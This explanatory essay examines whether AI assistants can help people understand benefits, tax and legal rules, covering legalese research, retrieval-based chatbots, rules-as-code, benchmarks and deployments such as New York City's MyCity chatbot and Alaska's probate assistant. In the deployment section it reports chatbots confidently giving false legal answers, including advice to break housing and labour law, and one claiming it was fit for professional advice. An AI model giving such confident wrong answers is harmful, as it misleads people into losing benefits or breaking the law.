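# Can AI assistants help ordinary people understand bureaucratic and legal rules without making them dependent?

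## Why are official rules hard to understand, and what would it mean to understand them?

An AI assistant is a program, built on a large language model, that answers questions in ordinary language. People now ask these programs questions they used to take to a lawyer, an advice centre or a relative who was good with forms, such as what benefits they can claim, what a contract binds them to, or whether they owe tax. Governments have started to run their own assistants. The British government officially launched one, GOV.UK Chat, in May 2026. It draws its answers from the guidance on the government's website and, like most assistants that serve a single site, is called a chatbot.

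A large language model is a statistical program that developers train on an enormous amount of text to predict the next word, or piece of a word, and then train further to respond usefully to questions. An assistant writes its answer by making these predictions one after another. The answer is usually fluent and often right, but fluency is no sign of truth, since the same process produces both correct and incorrect sentences. A fluent statement that is false, or that the model's sources do not support, is called a hallucination. Official tools can produce hallucinations too. The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), a British body that explains tax to people on low incomes, warned in *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) that GOV.UK Chat can in theory give "incorrect answers presented as fact".

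Two people can ask an AI assistant about the same rule, and one may come away able to use it while the other has only an answer and some trust in the program that wrote it. Both may feel equally well informed. To tell them apart, we need some account of why official rules are so hard to understand and what understanding them could reasonably mean for someone who will never be a lawyer.

### What it costs to deal with the state

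Public administration researchers use the term "administrative burden" for the trouble people go to when dealing with government. *Administrative Burden* (Moynihan, Herd and Harvey, 2014) divides it into three kinds of cost. Learning costs are the effort of finding out that a programme exists, whether one qualifies, what it pays and how to get it. Compliance costs are the forms, supporting documents and renewals. Psychological costs are the stigma, stress and loss of autonomy that come with the process. Herd and Moynihan's later book of the same name keeps this division.

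The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), the American food assistance program still often called food stamps, involves all of them. *AI Trust Reshaping Administrative Burdens* (Jo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes what applicants go through. They must understand the eligibility rules, gather pay stubs and a lease to prove hardship, attend an interview, and then read a decision letter full of bureaucratic language and calculations. Those who are approved must prove their eligibility again later and report changes such as a rise in income. Missing a report can end the benefit or lead to a fraud charge.

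Many people do not claim benefits they are entitled to. Moynihan and colleagues collected figures from the 2000s showing that about two-thirds of people eligible for SNAP received it, compared with nearly everyone eligible for universal programmes such as Social Security. About half of the eligible people who were not enrolled in SNAP believed they did not qualify. In one survey of people who probably qualified but received nothing, 27% said they would not apply. Many of them disliked the idea of living on handouts, or did not want other shoppers to see them paying with food stamps.

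An assistant that explains rules most directly affects the learning costs, and a little information can lower those considerably. When the American tax authority sent reminders about a tax credit for low earners to people who seemed to qualify, take-up rose by 41% among those who had not at first claimed it. Simple reminders worked better than complex ones. But people got money they were entitled to without learning the credit's rules, and anyone who argues that people should understand the rules has to account for that.

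The difficulty is sometimes deliberate. Moynihan and colleagues argue that politicians often choose the level of burden. They show that in Wisconsin's Medicaid programme (public health insurance for people on low incomes), the burden rose and fell with the philosophies of three successive governors. Some burden also has a legitimate purpose, because a benefit for poor people requires some way to establish who is poor.

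Outside the benefits system, the same people face landlords, creditors and employers, mostly without a lawyer. The Legal Services Corporation (LSC), the largest funder of civil legal aid in the United States, reports that low-income Americans get no legal help, or not enough, for 92% of their civil legal problems, and that the organisations it funds turn away 49% of the eligible people who come to them (LSC, 2026). LSC gave these figures in a request to Congress for $2.14 billion, so it has a reason to stress the need, but the 92% comes from a national survey of about 5,000 adults that the research organisation NORC carried out for LSC's *The Justice Gap* (2022). Of those who had not sought help with a problem, 46% gave worries about cost as a reason.

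For England and Wales, the Legal Services Board reports that 32% of people with a legal need in 2023 had that need go unmet. This figure isn't comparable with the American one, because it counts people of all incomes, while the American one counts the problems of the poor. Of all the questions put to the survey's 17,688 respondents, the ones that most sharply separated people with unmet needs from the rest were whether they had known where to find good information and whether they had understood their rights when the problem began. This is a correlation, and people whose cases went badly may well remember having understood less than they did. Still, it fits the idea that legibility matters, meaning how well people subject to a rule can find it, understand it and apply it to their own case.

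### What makes legal writing hard

The cognitive scientists Eric Martínez, Francis Mollica and Edward Gibson have spent several years trying to find out what is wrong with legal prose. For a 2022 paper, whose abstract beSpacific reprints, they compared contracts with nine other kinds of English in a collection of about ten million words, then ran two experiments with 184 people. Participants read either legal passages or versions that changed particular features but kept the meaning.

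The worst feature was centre-embedding, which means interrupting a sentence to define something before finishing it. An invented example is "A tenant who keeps a pet (meaning any animal, other than a guide dog, that lives in the flat for more than seven days) must pay a deposit." Putting the definition in a separate sentence fixes this. Readers also understood and remembered more when common words replaced rare ones, such as "tenant" for "lessee" and "landlord" for "lessor". Capital letters and the passive voice, which people often complain about, made no difference to difficulty, according to MIT News' *Objection*.

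The researchers attribute this difficulty to the limits of working memory. A reader has to remember the first half of the sentence while taking in the definition, and forgets some of it. On this account, contracts are hard to understand more because of bad writing than because of the specialised concepts that lawyers tend to blame.

Non-lawyers typically recalled about 38% of a legal document and 45 to 50% of a plain version. Researchers then gave the same tasks to more than 100 lawyers. MIT News' *Even lawyers don't like legalese* reports that the lawyers remembered about 45% of the legal text and over 50% of the plain one. Non-lawyers therefore remembered the plain version about as well as lawyers remembered the original. Another group of lawyers rated the plain contracts as equally enforceable and of higher quality.

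It is less clear how big the gain would be with real contracts. Ken Adams, a specialist in contract drafting, objected in Adams Drafting's *Lawyer Attitudes to Contracts Legalese* that the "legalese" sample printed in the lawyers' study was far worse than normal contract language. It contained the word *scienter*, which Adams found in only 13 contracts filed with the American securities regulator over 60 days, while "negligence" appeared in 3,742. If the other samples were like that one, the experiment compared plain text with something worse than most people sign. Adams also complained that the sample left out the stock phrases lawyers fight over, such as "time of the essence". Better syntax would do little to clarify those phrases, because their meaning is in dispute.

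Statutes are convoluted in the same way as contracts. *Even Laypeople Use Legalese* (Martinez, Mollica and Gibson, 2024) found several times more centre-embedded clauses, which are clauses placed in the middle of other clauses, in US federal laws than in newspapers, fiction or academic writing. The researchers then asked 200 people recruited online to write laws against crimes such as arson, and to write stories about people committing them. The laws were much more convoluted than the stories. In a second experiment, 80 people wrote a law and also described a law as a tour guide would to foreign visitors, and the laws were again more convoluted. The researchers conclude that the style signals authority, much as rhyme signals a magic spell.

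People with no legal training could write the tour guide's version, so the content of the law does not seem to require convoluted wording. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes that a program can explain the law, because an assistant that explains a statute does the same job as the tour guide.

### Reading the text and still getting it wrong

Someone can remember a clause, though, without knowing how it affects their own case. In *Read But Not Understood?*, Schwarcz, Cude and colleagues (2026) tested this harder skill of applying the rules. They described losses such as an electrical fire or a collapsed deck to about 2,500 American homeowners and asked how likely a typical insurance policy was to cover them. One group answered from general beliefs, while another first read the relevant passages of the country's most common homeowners policy.

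All seven cases had clear answers, so the text should have helped in each. In three of them, readers did worse than non-readers by roughly 18 to 33 percentage points. The text made no significant difference in a fourth case and helped in the other three, though by less than one might expect. Between about 20% and 72% of readers got the right answer, depending on the case. Readers were also more confident than non-readers, even in the three cases where they were more often wrong.

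Schwarcz and colleagues suspect that the order of the text misleads readers. An insurance policy often grants broad cover first and then removes part of it in later exclusions, so a person who stops reading or paying attention too early comes away with the opposite of the right answer. They call this explanation speculative, and they cannot tell from their data whether people skipped the ending or misread it. The effect may also be weaker in other documents, because insurance policies have an unusual structure. Sophisticated and better-off respondents did not do reliably better than the others. Experts can miss things too. In one case, an AI system that the four researchers used to check their own answers raised coverage issues they had not noticed at first.

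Plain wording helps readers apply a text, but they still make many mistakes. Schwarcz and colleagues describe a 1994 experiment in which Michael Masson and Mary Anne Waldron gave students and clerical staff excerpts from a mortgage, a lease renewal and other contracts, along with hypothetical questions about them. Even the best performers answered only about half the questions correctly with the original text, and about two-thirds with a simplified one. Readers also misjudge how much they understand. In a 1970 study of tenants, about 70% thought most of their lease terms were fairly easy to understand, but only about half could answer simple questions about specific terms.

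### The helpers people already had

People have long relied on others to deal with official rules. Taxpayers hire accountants or buy software that asks questions and fills in the return. Benefit applicants go to caseworkers, who are trained to guide people through the programmes, or ask friends and online forums. The Law Gazette reports that in the 2023 survey for England and Wales, 19% of adults who got support with a legal issue had a solicitor as their main adviser, and 11% had help from non-professionals such as friends or family.

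Much of this help works. Moynihan and colleagues cite studies in which contact with tax preparers or trade unions raised the take-up of benefits. They also cite an experiment in which help with the federal student-aid form greatly increased both applications and college enrolment, without students needing to master the aid formula.

So people were dependent before AI, in the sense that they relied on helpers whose answers they could not check, replace or do without. An assistant might increase that dependence if people who used to read the guidance now ask a program and stop there. It might only shift the dependence if a client swaps an accountant for a chatbot and understands as little as before. Or it might reduce it if someone learns enough from the exchange to manage the next form alone. For a person behind the 92% figure, the realistic alternative to an assistant is often no help at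 all, so comparing assistants with a good solicitor is not very relevant.

Jo and colleagues set up an assistant to answer questions from the SNAP policy manual and let ten applicants try it, each of whom had been rejected at least once. Trusting the assistant seemed able to reduce all three kinds of cost, but it also added new ones. The applicants often preferred the assistant or human officials without clear evidence of how well either performed. With only ten volunteers from one Reddit forum, nine of them with degrees, the study cannot show how common this is.

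### When relying on an expert is reasonable

The philosopher John Hardwig did not see all this reliance as a failing. *Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985) begins with how many things each of us believes without holding the evidence, such as that smoking causes lung cancer or that the car keeps stalling because of the carburettor. Anyone could look into any one of these beliefs, but nobody could look into them all.

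Suppose that A, an expert, has evidence for a claim, and B, a layperson, has none. B may still have good reasons to believe that A has good reasons, because B knows that A has done the long, systematic inquiry the question needs. B's reasons are unusual in that they concern A rather than the claim, and learning them doesn't strengthen the case for the claim itself. Hardwig concedes in a footnote that some philosophers would still call these reasons evidence, but replies that they depend on A's reasons whatever one calls them. Hardwig concludes that B's belief is rational, and that anyone who insisted on independent judgment about everything would end up with beliefs that were "relatively uninformed, unreliable, crude".

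Hardwig argues that laypeople may raise objections but must let the expert decide whether those objections are any good. They should defer unless they think the expert is biased, lying or covering for colleagues. A patient, for example, should not read up a little and then make a diagnosis. Hardwig also describes a physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not know how a given number in it was obtained. Hardwig concludes that either people can know things "vicariously", perhaps without fully understanding them, or only the group knows anything in such cases.

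Hardwig's argument seems largely right for accountants and solicitors, and it is a real challenge to the hope that everyone should understand the rules they live under. It is harder to apply to an AI assistant, because it requires people to have good reasons to trust an expert, and the chain of trust must end with someone who holds the evidence. With GOV.UK Chat, the chain ends in official guidance, which is a good source, but the answer on the screen may not match that guidance. A user who trusts the answer because it is well written does not have the kind of reason Hardwig meant. A published record of accuracy on similar questions would be a much better reason.

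Official rules also differ from Hardwig's examples, such as whether a quark is a fundamental particle, because the answer depends on who is asking. Whether someone owes tax depends on facts about that person, many of which only that person has, and the answer changes when the facts do. Even a perfect expert would need those facts. A good accountant asks for them, but if the helper does not ask, the client has to know enough to volunteer the relevant ones.

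### Four tests of understanding

Philosophers usually take understanding to be more than having true beliefs. To understand why something is so, a person has to see how the reasons produce the result and have some idea of what would happen if things were different. Shevchenko (2024), in *On epistemic dependence*, lists a possible gap between knowledge and understanding among the undesirable consequences of accepting the dependence thesis uncritically. A tenant whose solicitor says that a clause is unenforceable may well know that it is, but may be unable to tell whether the clause in next year's lease is any different.

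People need a working understanding of official rules, which is more modest than a lawyer's. It means being able to say why a rule gives its result, see what would change that result, and notice or contest a wrong one. Four tests can check whether someone has this understanding.

- Can the person restate the reason for the result in their own words?
- Can they apply the rule correctly when the facts change?
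- Can they spot an error in an answer or a decision?
- Can they contest a wrong decision, which means pointing to the fact or the condition that the decision-maker got wrong?

People can pass some of these tests and fail others. Many people can apply a rule correctly without being able to put it into words. Contesting a decision also takes time, nerve and keeping track of deadlines, so someone who fails to do it may still understand the rule. None of the tests requires having read the statute.

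### A pension of £33,000

The winter fuel payment is money, typically £200, that the British government pays to pensioners towards their heating. Since the winter of 2025 to 2026, some of them have had to give it back. According to the government's page *If your income is over £35,000*, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, takes the payment back from anyone whose total income exceeds that figure, not counting a partner's income. HMRC's *PAYE14020* states that the charge equals the full amount of the payment, so someone £1 over the limit loses all of it. MoneyWeek's *HMRC to start clawing back Winter Fuel Payments from certain pensioners* explains that state and private pensions, dividends and interest on savings all count as income. LITRG's *Winter fuel payment charge* adds that people who were receiving pension credit or certain other means-tested benefits in the qualifying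 week do not pay the charge.

In May 2026 LITRG asked GOV.UK Chat whether a person with a pension of £33,000 had to repay the money. The answer began with "No" and further down included a suggestion to check whether one's income was over the threshold, with a link to the correct guidance. The "No" was probably right for someone with no other income, but the threshold applies to total taxable income, and the question had mentioned only a pension. LITRG worried that people would read the first line and stop. The homeowners who did worse with their policy in front of them seem to have read text in a similar order, with the welcome part first and the restriction later.

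Two pensioners might both read that answer. One remembers only the "No". The other follows the link and remembers the rule, which is to compare their own total taxable income with £35,000. Both are right for now, and a quiz that asked only "Do you have to repay?" would not reveal the difference in what they understand.

Then each of them receives £3,000 of taxable interest from savings, which brings each person's total income to £36,000. The one who kept only the "No" still believes it until the tax bill goes up by about £17 a month. HMRC's *Pensioners urged to be alert to Winter Fuel Payment scams* gives that figure for recovering a typical payment through the tax code. The one who kept the rule does the sum and expects the charge. That person can also see that £2,000 of interest would not have triggered the charge, since it applies only when income is over £35,000, and that £3,000 of interest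 in a partner's account would not have triggered it either.

The difference matters most when HMRC makes a mistake. Suppose it recovers the payment from someone with an income of £33,000 because it has added in their partner's earnings. A person who knows the rule can point out that a partner's income does not count, while a person who was only told "No" has the correct conclusion but can defend it only by saying that a chatbot agreed.

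The first pensioner had to know that interest on savings can affect a heating payment to see any reason to ask the chatbot again. The chatbot's "No" left this out, though it would have taken only one sentence to explain. If the pensioner had asked again and included the interest, the chatbot might well have given the right answer. The mistake was not ruinous, since it involved £200. A tool can also avoid the problem without teaching anybody anything, as HMRC's online checker does by requiring the user to enter total income, which decides the matter.

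## How does an assistant turn a rule into an answer, and where do errors enter?

HMRC's online checker and GOV.UK Chat can both tell a pensioner whether they have to repay the winter fuel payment. The checker compares the pensioner's income with £35,000. The chatbot searches official guidance for relevant passages and writes a reply from them, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A general-purpose assistant such as ChatGPT may do neither and instead answer from its training or from whatever a web search returns.

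A question about American food assistance shows where each method tends to go wrong. Suppose someone who has just lost a job types, "I have $10,000 in savings. Can I get food stamps?" The federal government sets the framework for SNAP, the food stamp program, but the states run it and set some of the rules. Guarino reports in *AI models are getting dramatically better at complex policy questions* that 37 states and the District of Columbia don't limit savings and 13 states do. The person hasn't mentioned living in Texas, which has a limit.

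### One question through a RAG system

The system first has to interpret the question. A language model often rewrites it as a search query, perhaps "SNAP resource limit", since benefit manuals call savings "resources". The question leaves out the state, who else lives in the household, what they earn and whether anyone is elderly or disabled, and any of these can change the answer. A system that searches without asking for these details will produce an answer that is right for only some households.

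Before anyone asks a question, developers collect the official documents and split them into chunks, often a few paragraphs long. A program turns each chunk into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that passages about similar things get similar numbers. The system converts the user's question in the same way and fetches the closest chunks, so it can find a passage on "resources" for someone who wrote "savings". But passages with similar meanings can apply to different people. One state's paragraph on savings may read much like another state's, or like its own version from last year. Unless developers label each chunk with its place and date and filter by those labels, the search can easily return a passage for the wrong state or year.

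The documents also cause problems. Digital Government Hub's *AI-Powered Rules as Code* describes four experiments that a Georgetown University team ran on SNAP and Medicaid rules in 2024 and early 2025. California's SNAP manual ran to 1,395 pages. Georgia had split its manual into many files, which the team had to merge. Part of California's Medicaid plan was a scan on which someone had crossed out revoked policy in pen. A program that extracts the words but misses the pen marks will treat the old rule as current.

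The first search is quick and rough, so many systems then use a slower model to compare each passage with the question and re-rank the results. The Georgetown team needed this step because manuals sometimes scattered the details of a single rule across several sections. The model may still miss a decisive passage, such as an exception in another chapter, either because the system passed on too few chunks to include it or because it passed on so many that the model overlooked it. When the team asked for Georgia's SNAP eligibility criteria, one reply began with an age range of 53 to 59 and went on to voluntary enrolment in a work programme. The model had apparently found a passage about work rules and presented it as the rules for everybody. Evaluators gave the reply the lowest possible mark for accuracy, completeness and relevance.

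The language model then writes the answer, usually with an instruction to use only the passages supplied. It still writes by predicting words, so it can add a claim that the passages don't support. The risk is greater when the search has missed the relevant passage. The Georgetown team saw this when their database lacked the text on Georgia's certification period, which is how long a household receives SNAP before it has to renew. The model gave the wrong period instead of reporting that the information was missing.

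Some systems check a draft answer before showing it. A second model may compare the draft with the passages the search found, and the system withholds the draft if the passages don't support it. This check can catch an invented figure but not a missing exception, because the draft still agrees with everything the search found. For the same reason, it would let through an accurate summary of Pennsylvania's rules for a person in Texas. A stricter check would still miss these errors, and it would block more correct answers.

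The Georgetown experiments are consistent with this. When the team gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the official manuals, its SNAP answers averaged between 83% and 97% for accuracy, depending on the state, but only between 35% and 63% for completeness. Two people who were not experts in the states' policies scored the answers, and GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the scores are weak evidence of how good today's systems are. The gap between accuracy and completeness is more likely to persist, because even a better model can't use a passage that the search didn't retrieve.

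### Answering without the manual

A general-purpose assistant that doesn't search relies only on its training. The Georgetown team tested this by asking GPT-4o to fill in a template of SNAP rules for Georgia, Pennsylvania and Texas from memory. It got the work requirements right, which are much the same everywhere. It got the income and asset limits wrong in all three states, including the number that the person with $10,000 needed. When it was given the manuals, it got nearly every value right.

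Guarino found that earlier models tended to answer that someone with those savings was probably not eligible, which is bad advice in most of the country. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and several other newer models answered that it depended on the state, and listed the 13 states with limits. The earlier answer might have been right by luck for the person in Texas, but it could have stopped an eligible person in Pennsylvania from applying, since many people who qualify for SNAP already believe that they don't.

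Searching the open web brings in newer information, but it also brings in advice sites, other states' pages and outdated guidance that is still online. Some models do slightly worse on SNAP questions with a search tool than without one. Web searches also can't find a procedure that a state keeps in an internal manual.

### Letting a program decide

With "rules as code", an explicit program works out the result. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) uses the term for an official version of the rules that computers can read and apply consistently. For the savings question, the program would contain each state's limit and its exceptions, take the relevant facts as input, and compute the answer. The same facts would always give the same result, and a reviewer could point to the line of code that determined it.

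Arithmetic is one reason to prefer this. *TaxCalcBench* (Bock, Molisee and colleagues, 2025) gave language models all the information needed for a set of simplified American tax returns. The best models of mid-2025 got fewer than a third of the returns right. They misused tax tables, an error ordinary tax software doesn't make, and they also miscalculated and misjudged eligibility.

A language model can still handle the conversation. *Hybrid AI Patterns* (2026) describes a system in which the model only translates the person's words into fields, each with a closed list of permitted values, and the program applies its own rules to make the decision. If the model enters a value that isn't on the list, the program refuses the request and identifies the faulty field. This prevents the model from making up a category, but it can still record a permitted value that is wrong, such as "Pennsylvania"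 for someone in Texas.

The model can also explain a result after another program has calculated it. PolicyEngine, a program that computes American taxes and benefits, described in Ahmadi, Ghenis and colleagues (2026), *policyengine*, has a feature that uses AI to explain its results. Digital Government Hub reports that people can use it to explore "what-if" scenarios and see which factors affect the amount. This could help people gain a working understanding, because they can change one fact, such as their savings, and see whether the result changes. The explanation could still misdescribe a correct calculation, but users could compare the two.

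Getting the rules into the program is the hard part. The Georgetown team asked GPT-4o to write code that decides whether a SNAP applicant in Georgia has to register for work. When the request was brief, the program relied on the applicant's school status without collecting it, and crashed. A detailed request produced the best code, but it contained fixed thresholds that would go out of date. When the team worked in stages, from a summary to an outline to code, details were lost. For example, the outline exempted every caretaker, but the rule exempts only those looking after a child under six or someone incapacitated.

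Today's models write far better code than GPT-4o did, and a program that crashes is the lesser danger anyway, because somebody notices. A program that wrongly exempted every caretaker would run smoothly and make the same mistake for each person in that position. (One correction would also fix it for all of them, which is not true of a chatbot's errors.)

Later work has made the translation more reliable, but it still needs checking. *Executable Governance for AI* (2025) turned policy documents into machine-readable rules that came close to human versions, but warns that models can produce "plausible but incorrect rules", especially from ambiguous wording. *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (2025) got strong results by pairing a model with tax rules that people had translated by hand. It acknowledges that relying on such translations is a constraint, though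 projects in France and Canada and private American tax companies already produce them. Some developers save effort by simplifying. *Due Process on Hold* (2026) notes that online benefits calculators, which reduce long official forms to a few questions, may be easier to use but less accurate.

### What Public Benefits Bench measured

Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* (2026) is the most comprehensive test of general-purpose assistants on benefits questions. Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI models, assembled 459 SNAP questions covering all 50 states and two territories, and uses 230 of them for its published scores. For each question, policy experts validated a list of criteria that a reliable answer should meet, about seven on average. A model's score is the share of these criteria that its answers meet.

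Vals AI tested each model on single replies and on conversations, both with and without web search. Another model, GPT-5.5, played the client in the conversations, and a third, Claude Opus 4.7, marked the answers. When Vals AI compared this marker with human experts on 124 criteria, they agreed 80.6% of the time. The marker was too strict about twice as often as it was too lenient, so the published scores may be a little low.

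Vals AI published the results in June 2026. It has since moved to a new version of the test and now gives rather different figures for the June study.

| Average score in the June 2026 study | Original version | Current version |
|---|---|---|
| Single reply, no search | 42.9% | 28.2% |
| Single reply with search | 49.5% | 32.7% |
| Conversation, no search | 50.0% | 52.7% |
| Conversation with search | 56.3% | 58.4% |

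In the original version, Claude Fable 5 scored highest, at 71.7% with both search and conversation, compared with 62.1% for Claude Opus 4.8. The current table leaves out Fable 5, but that can't explain the changes, because Opus 4.8's scores also changed. Its score for a single reply without search fell from 53.1% to 36.6%, while its score with both search and conversation rose to 68.1%.

In both versions, models do best when they can search and converse, but the average gain from conversation is about 7 points in one and 24 in the other. Vals AI compares the benefit to that of a well-run interview in a SNAP office, which makes sense, since a fact missing at the start can cause errors in every later step. But the simulated client may be unusually helpful. In the sample conversation that Vals AI published, the client's instructions included points that a good answer should cover, such as the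 notice people get before they lose unused benefits. The client asked about that notice, which a real person who didn't know it existed wouldn't do.

By 12 October 2026, the leading scores had risen to 76.9% for Claude Opus 5, 74.9% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 73.8% for Wonder Full. Newer models did not always do better, as GPT-6 Sol scored 56.6%, below the older GPT 5.5. Claude Opus 5 took about half an hour and nearly $4 per test, so its score does not show what people get from a free chatbot that replies in seconds. Cost may be a smaller obstacle than time, because MiMo V2.6 Pro scored 68.9% at eight cents per test, though it took even longer.

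The experts who reviewed the failures found that models struggled when the answer depended on a local office's procedures, when the law had recently changed, and when several rules interacted. Better models help most with interacting rules. For the other two problems, someone has to publish the office's procedures or update the page after the law changes.

### Guessing and declining

When the right passage is missing, it is usually best for the assistant to say that it doesn't know and suggest where to ask. Models differ widely in how often they do this. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), from the AI testing firm Artificial Analysis, tests models on factual questions from fields including law, health and business. Of the questions a model failed to answer correctly, it reports the share on which the model gave a wrong answer instead of a partial one or none. In autumn 2026 this rate was 4% for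 Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

Only Claude Fable 5.2 gave more correct answers than GPT-6.2 Astra on the same test. Answering many questions correctly and declining to answer when unsure are separate abilities, and developers can change the second quite fast. Artificial Analysis (2026) recorded a fall from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra.

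Firms call this figure the "hallucination rate". A rate of 59% means that the model answered wrongly, rather than declining, on 59% of the questions it failed to get right, not that 59% of all its answers were wrong. An assistant that answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, gets 18 wrong and declines 12 has a rate of 60%, since 18 is 60% of the 30 it failed to get right. One that answers 50 correctly, gets 2 wrong and declines 48 has a rate of 4%. The second assistant misleads far fewer people but leaves many more without an answer. Someone who can ring an advice line should probably prefer it. For someone with no other help, the choice is harder and depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do.

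Different tests can also give very different hallucination figures for the same model. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, reports that OpenAI changed its figure for GPT-6 Astra from 4.2% to 2%, while Artificial Analysis found 51%. Such a percentage means little unless the reader knows which questions it covers and what its denominator is. Neither figure comes from benefits questions. A good RAG system should reduce the need to guess, but a model's tendency to guess still matters whenever the search doesn't find the answer.

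### What a single percentage leaves out

The scores in Vals AI's June results count criteria met rather than correct answers. Vals AI's own summary confuses the two when it says that the top model answered correctly only 71.7% of the time, so that people still get incorrect answers nearly 30% of the time. An assistant that gets the rule right but leaves out a phone number fails a criterion, and so does one that tells an eligible family not to apply.

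The way incomplete answers are scored can greatly change an assistant's measured success rate. Suppose each question has seven criteria and an assistant meets 77% of them overall, which is about the current best. If the misses fell at random, only about one answer in six would meet all seven. Misses probably cluster in the harder questions, so the real share should be higher, but it could still be far below 77%. If only answers containing a false statement counted as failures, the success rate for the same transcripts might be much higher.

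In the sample conversation on Vals AI's site, the client asks how long unused SNAP money stays on the card after eligibility ends in Missouri. Federal rules let a state remove the money either after nine months without account activity or nine months after each deposit, regardless of activity. Missouri counts from the deposit, but the assistant couldn't find this, partly because the state keeps its policy memos behind a password. It told the client so and advised spending each deposit within nine months to be safe. The answer scored three out of five, although anyone who followed that advice would have kept their money.

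A reply that confidently described the wrong option but got everything else right might have scored higher than this one and cost the client months of food money. Vals AI acknowledges that it doesn't yet weight questions by what is at stake, and that failing to give an office's opening hours is very different from misleading someone about their eligibility.

The average also depends on which questions are in the test. In the current version, models averaged 41% on questions about denials and 42% on fraud, compared with 60% on work requirements. People facing a denial or a fraud charge have the most to lose, but the published test contains only three questions on denials and six on fraud, compared with 43 on income. Three and six questions are too few to show how badly assistants do on those subjects, and a model could get all nine wrong and lose only about four points overall.

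## What happened when governments, courts and legal-aid groups put chatbots into use?

Since 2023, several public bodies and charities have let people put their own questions to a chatbot. A wrong answer could make someone lose a benefit, which can't happen in benchmarks such as Vals AI's, where experts prepare the questions. Four projects have a long enough record to compare: New York City's chatbot for business owners, the Alaska courts' chatbot for people settling a relative's estate, a British Columbia charity's chatbot for everyday legal problems, and the British government's GOV.UK Chat.

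Newer chatbots are harder to judge. Singapore's government was still testing its chatbot in August 2026, according to *Singapore government beta testing new chatbot to make official information more accessible* (CNA, 2026). The US government opened America.gov in September. *There's now an official US government AI chatbot* (Washenko, 2026) reports that the administration wants it to become the main portal for federal services. In an early test, Gounder asked it 37 health questions and got both right and wrong answers (*I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*, 2026).

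### New York's chatbot for business owners

New York City launched its chatbot on 16 October 2023 as part of MyCity, its new website for city services. In *Mayor Adams Releases First-of-Its-Kind Plan* (2023), the NYC Mayor's Office promised business owners "trusted information from more than 2,000 NYC Business web pages", including advice on avoiding violations and fines. The same announcement introduced a plan to develop a framework for judging the risks of AI tools, so the city released the chatbot before it had that framework.

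Five months later, in March 2024, journalists asked it ordinary questions about running a business or letting a flat. The Markup's *Businesses Are Being Told to Break the Law By This NYC AI Chatbot* describes the results. The chatbot answered that landlords did not have to accept tenants who pay with government housing vouchers. In New York it is illegal to turn tenants away for that reason, except in small buildings where the landlord or the landlord's family lives. The chatbot also answered that employers could take their workers' tips and that a restaurant could refuse cash, although a 2020 city law requires businesses to accept it. When Rosalind Black, the housing director of the legal-aid organisation Legal Services NYC, then tried the chatbot, it wrongly told her that landlords may lock tenants out and may charge whatever rent they like.

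*New York City's AI chatbot has been telling businesses to break the law* (Offenhartz, 2024) reports more wrong answers that came out over the following days, including that a business could fire a worker who complains about sexual harassment and that a restaurant could serve cheese a rat had nibbled. The answer about cheese is probably the least dangerous, since few restaurant owners would believe it, but a shopkeeper who has never heard of the cash law has no reason to doubt the answer about cash.

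The answers also varied. One reporter at one point got the correct answer about vouchers, but when ten Markup staff members each asked the same question, all ten got the wrong answer. People often check advice by asking again or having a friend ask, but a landlord who did that here would probably have become more confident in a mistake.

It isn't clear why a system meant to draw on official pages got these questions wrong. Perhaps the pages for business owners contained little about housing law and the model supplied the rest itself, but that is a guess. Before the launch, the city either didn't find or didn't fix wrong answers to common questions that a housing lawyer could have checked in an afternoon. The city replied that the chatbot had given thousands of people timely and accurate answers, which may well be true. The reporters published the failures they found rather than a score on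 a fixed set of questions, and the city gave no error rate, so nobody can say how often the chatbot was wrong.

The city kept it online. Mayor Eric Adams argued that new technology gets fixed by letting users find the problems. His argument has some merit because users ask things that developers don't expect, but questions from landlords about vouchers were predictable. Los Angeles had taken a more limited approach. Its chatbots use no language model and rely on content the city has closely curated.

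New York strengthened its warnings instead. The page already had a small note that the chatbot might produce incorrect content. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active Despite Widespread Evidence It's Encouraging Illegal Behavior* reports that the city now described the chatbot there as a beta product, told users to check its answers against the links provided, and warned them not to treat the answers as legal or professional advice. But the chatbot often provided no links, and when a reporter asked whether it was suitable for professional business advice, it said yes. The new warning also seemed at odds with the city's stated reason for building the tool, which was to help business owners follow the rules.

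Over time the city improved some answers and seems to have narrowed the range of questions the chatbot would answer. In January 2026 Zohran Mamdani, who succeeded Adams as mayor, was looking for savings. He called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and put its cost at around half a million dollars. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) adds that the foundations alone reportedly cost nearly $600,000 to build. By 4 February the city had taken the chatbot down and posted a notice that the beta test had ended.

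Nobody knows whether any landlord turned a tenant away because of the chatbot. The city's policy was to review questions to improve the answers and otherwise delete the data within 30 days. Even with every transcript, the city would have had to contact users to find out what they did next.

### Alaska's guide to probate

Alaska's courts attempted something much smaller, a chatbot called the Alaska Virtual Assistant (AVA) that covers only probate, the court process for passing on a dead person's property. The court system already ran a family-law telephone helpline, where staff listen to a caller's situation and explain the procedure without giving legal advice. It wanted a cheap chatbot to do the same for probate. The National Center for State Courts, a nonprofit that advises American courts, gave an initial grant, and a legal technology company called LawDroid built the system.

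NBC News' *Alaska's court system built an AI chatbot. It didn't go smoothly* (2026) reports that the team planned to finish in three months and took well over a year, partly because of hallucinations. The team had restricted AVA to the court's own material, but when testers asked where to get legal help, it suggested the alumni network of Alaska's law school, though the state has no law school. Many Alaskans would spot that mistake at once, but a son or daughter handling the estate from another state might waste time looking for the school. Aubrie Souza, a consultant on the project, said the team had trouble with hallucinations in every model it tried.

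Testing also revealed a problem with tone. Early versions offered condolences, which the team removed after testers said they were tired of hearing from everyone how sorry they were.

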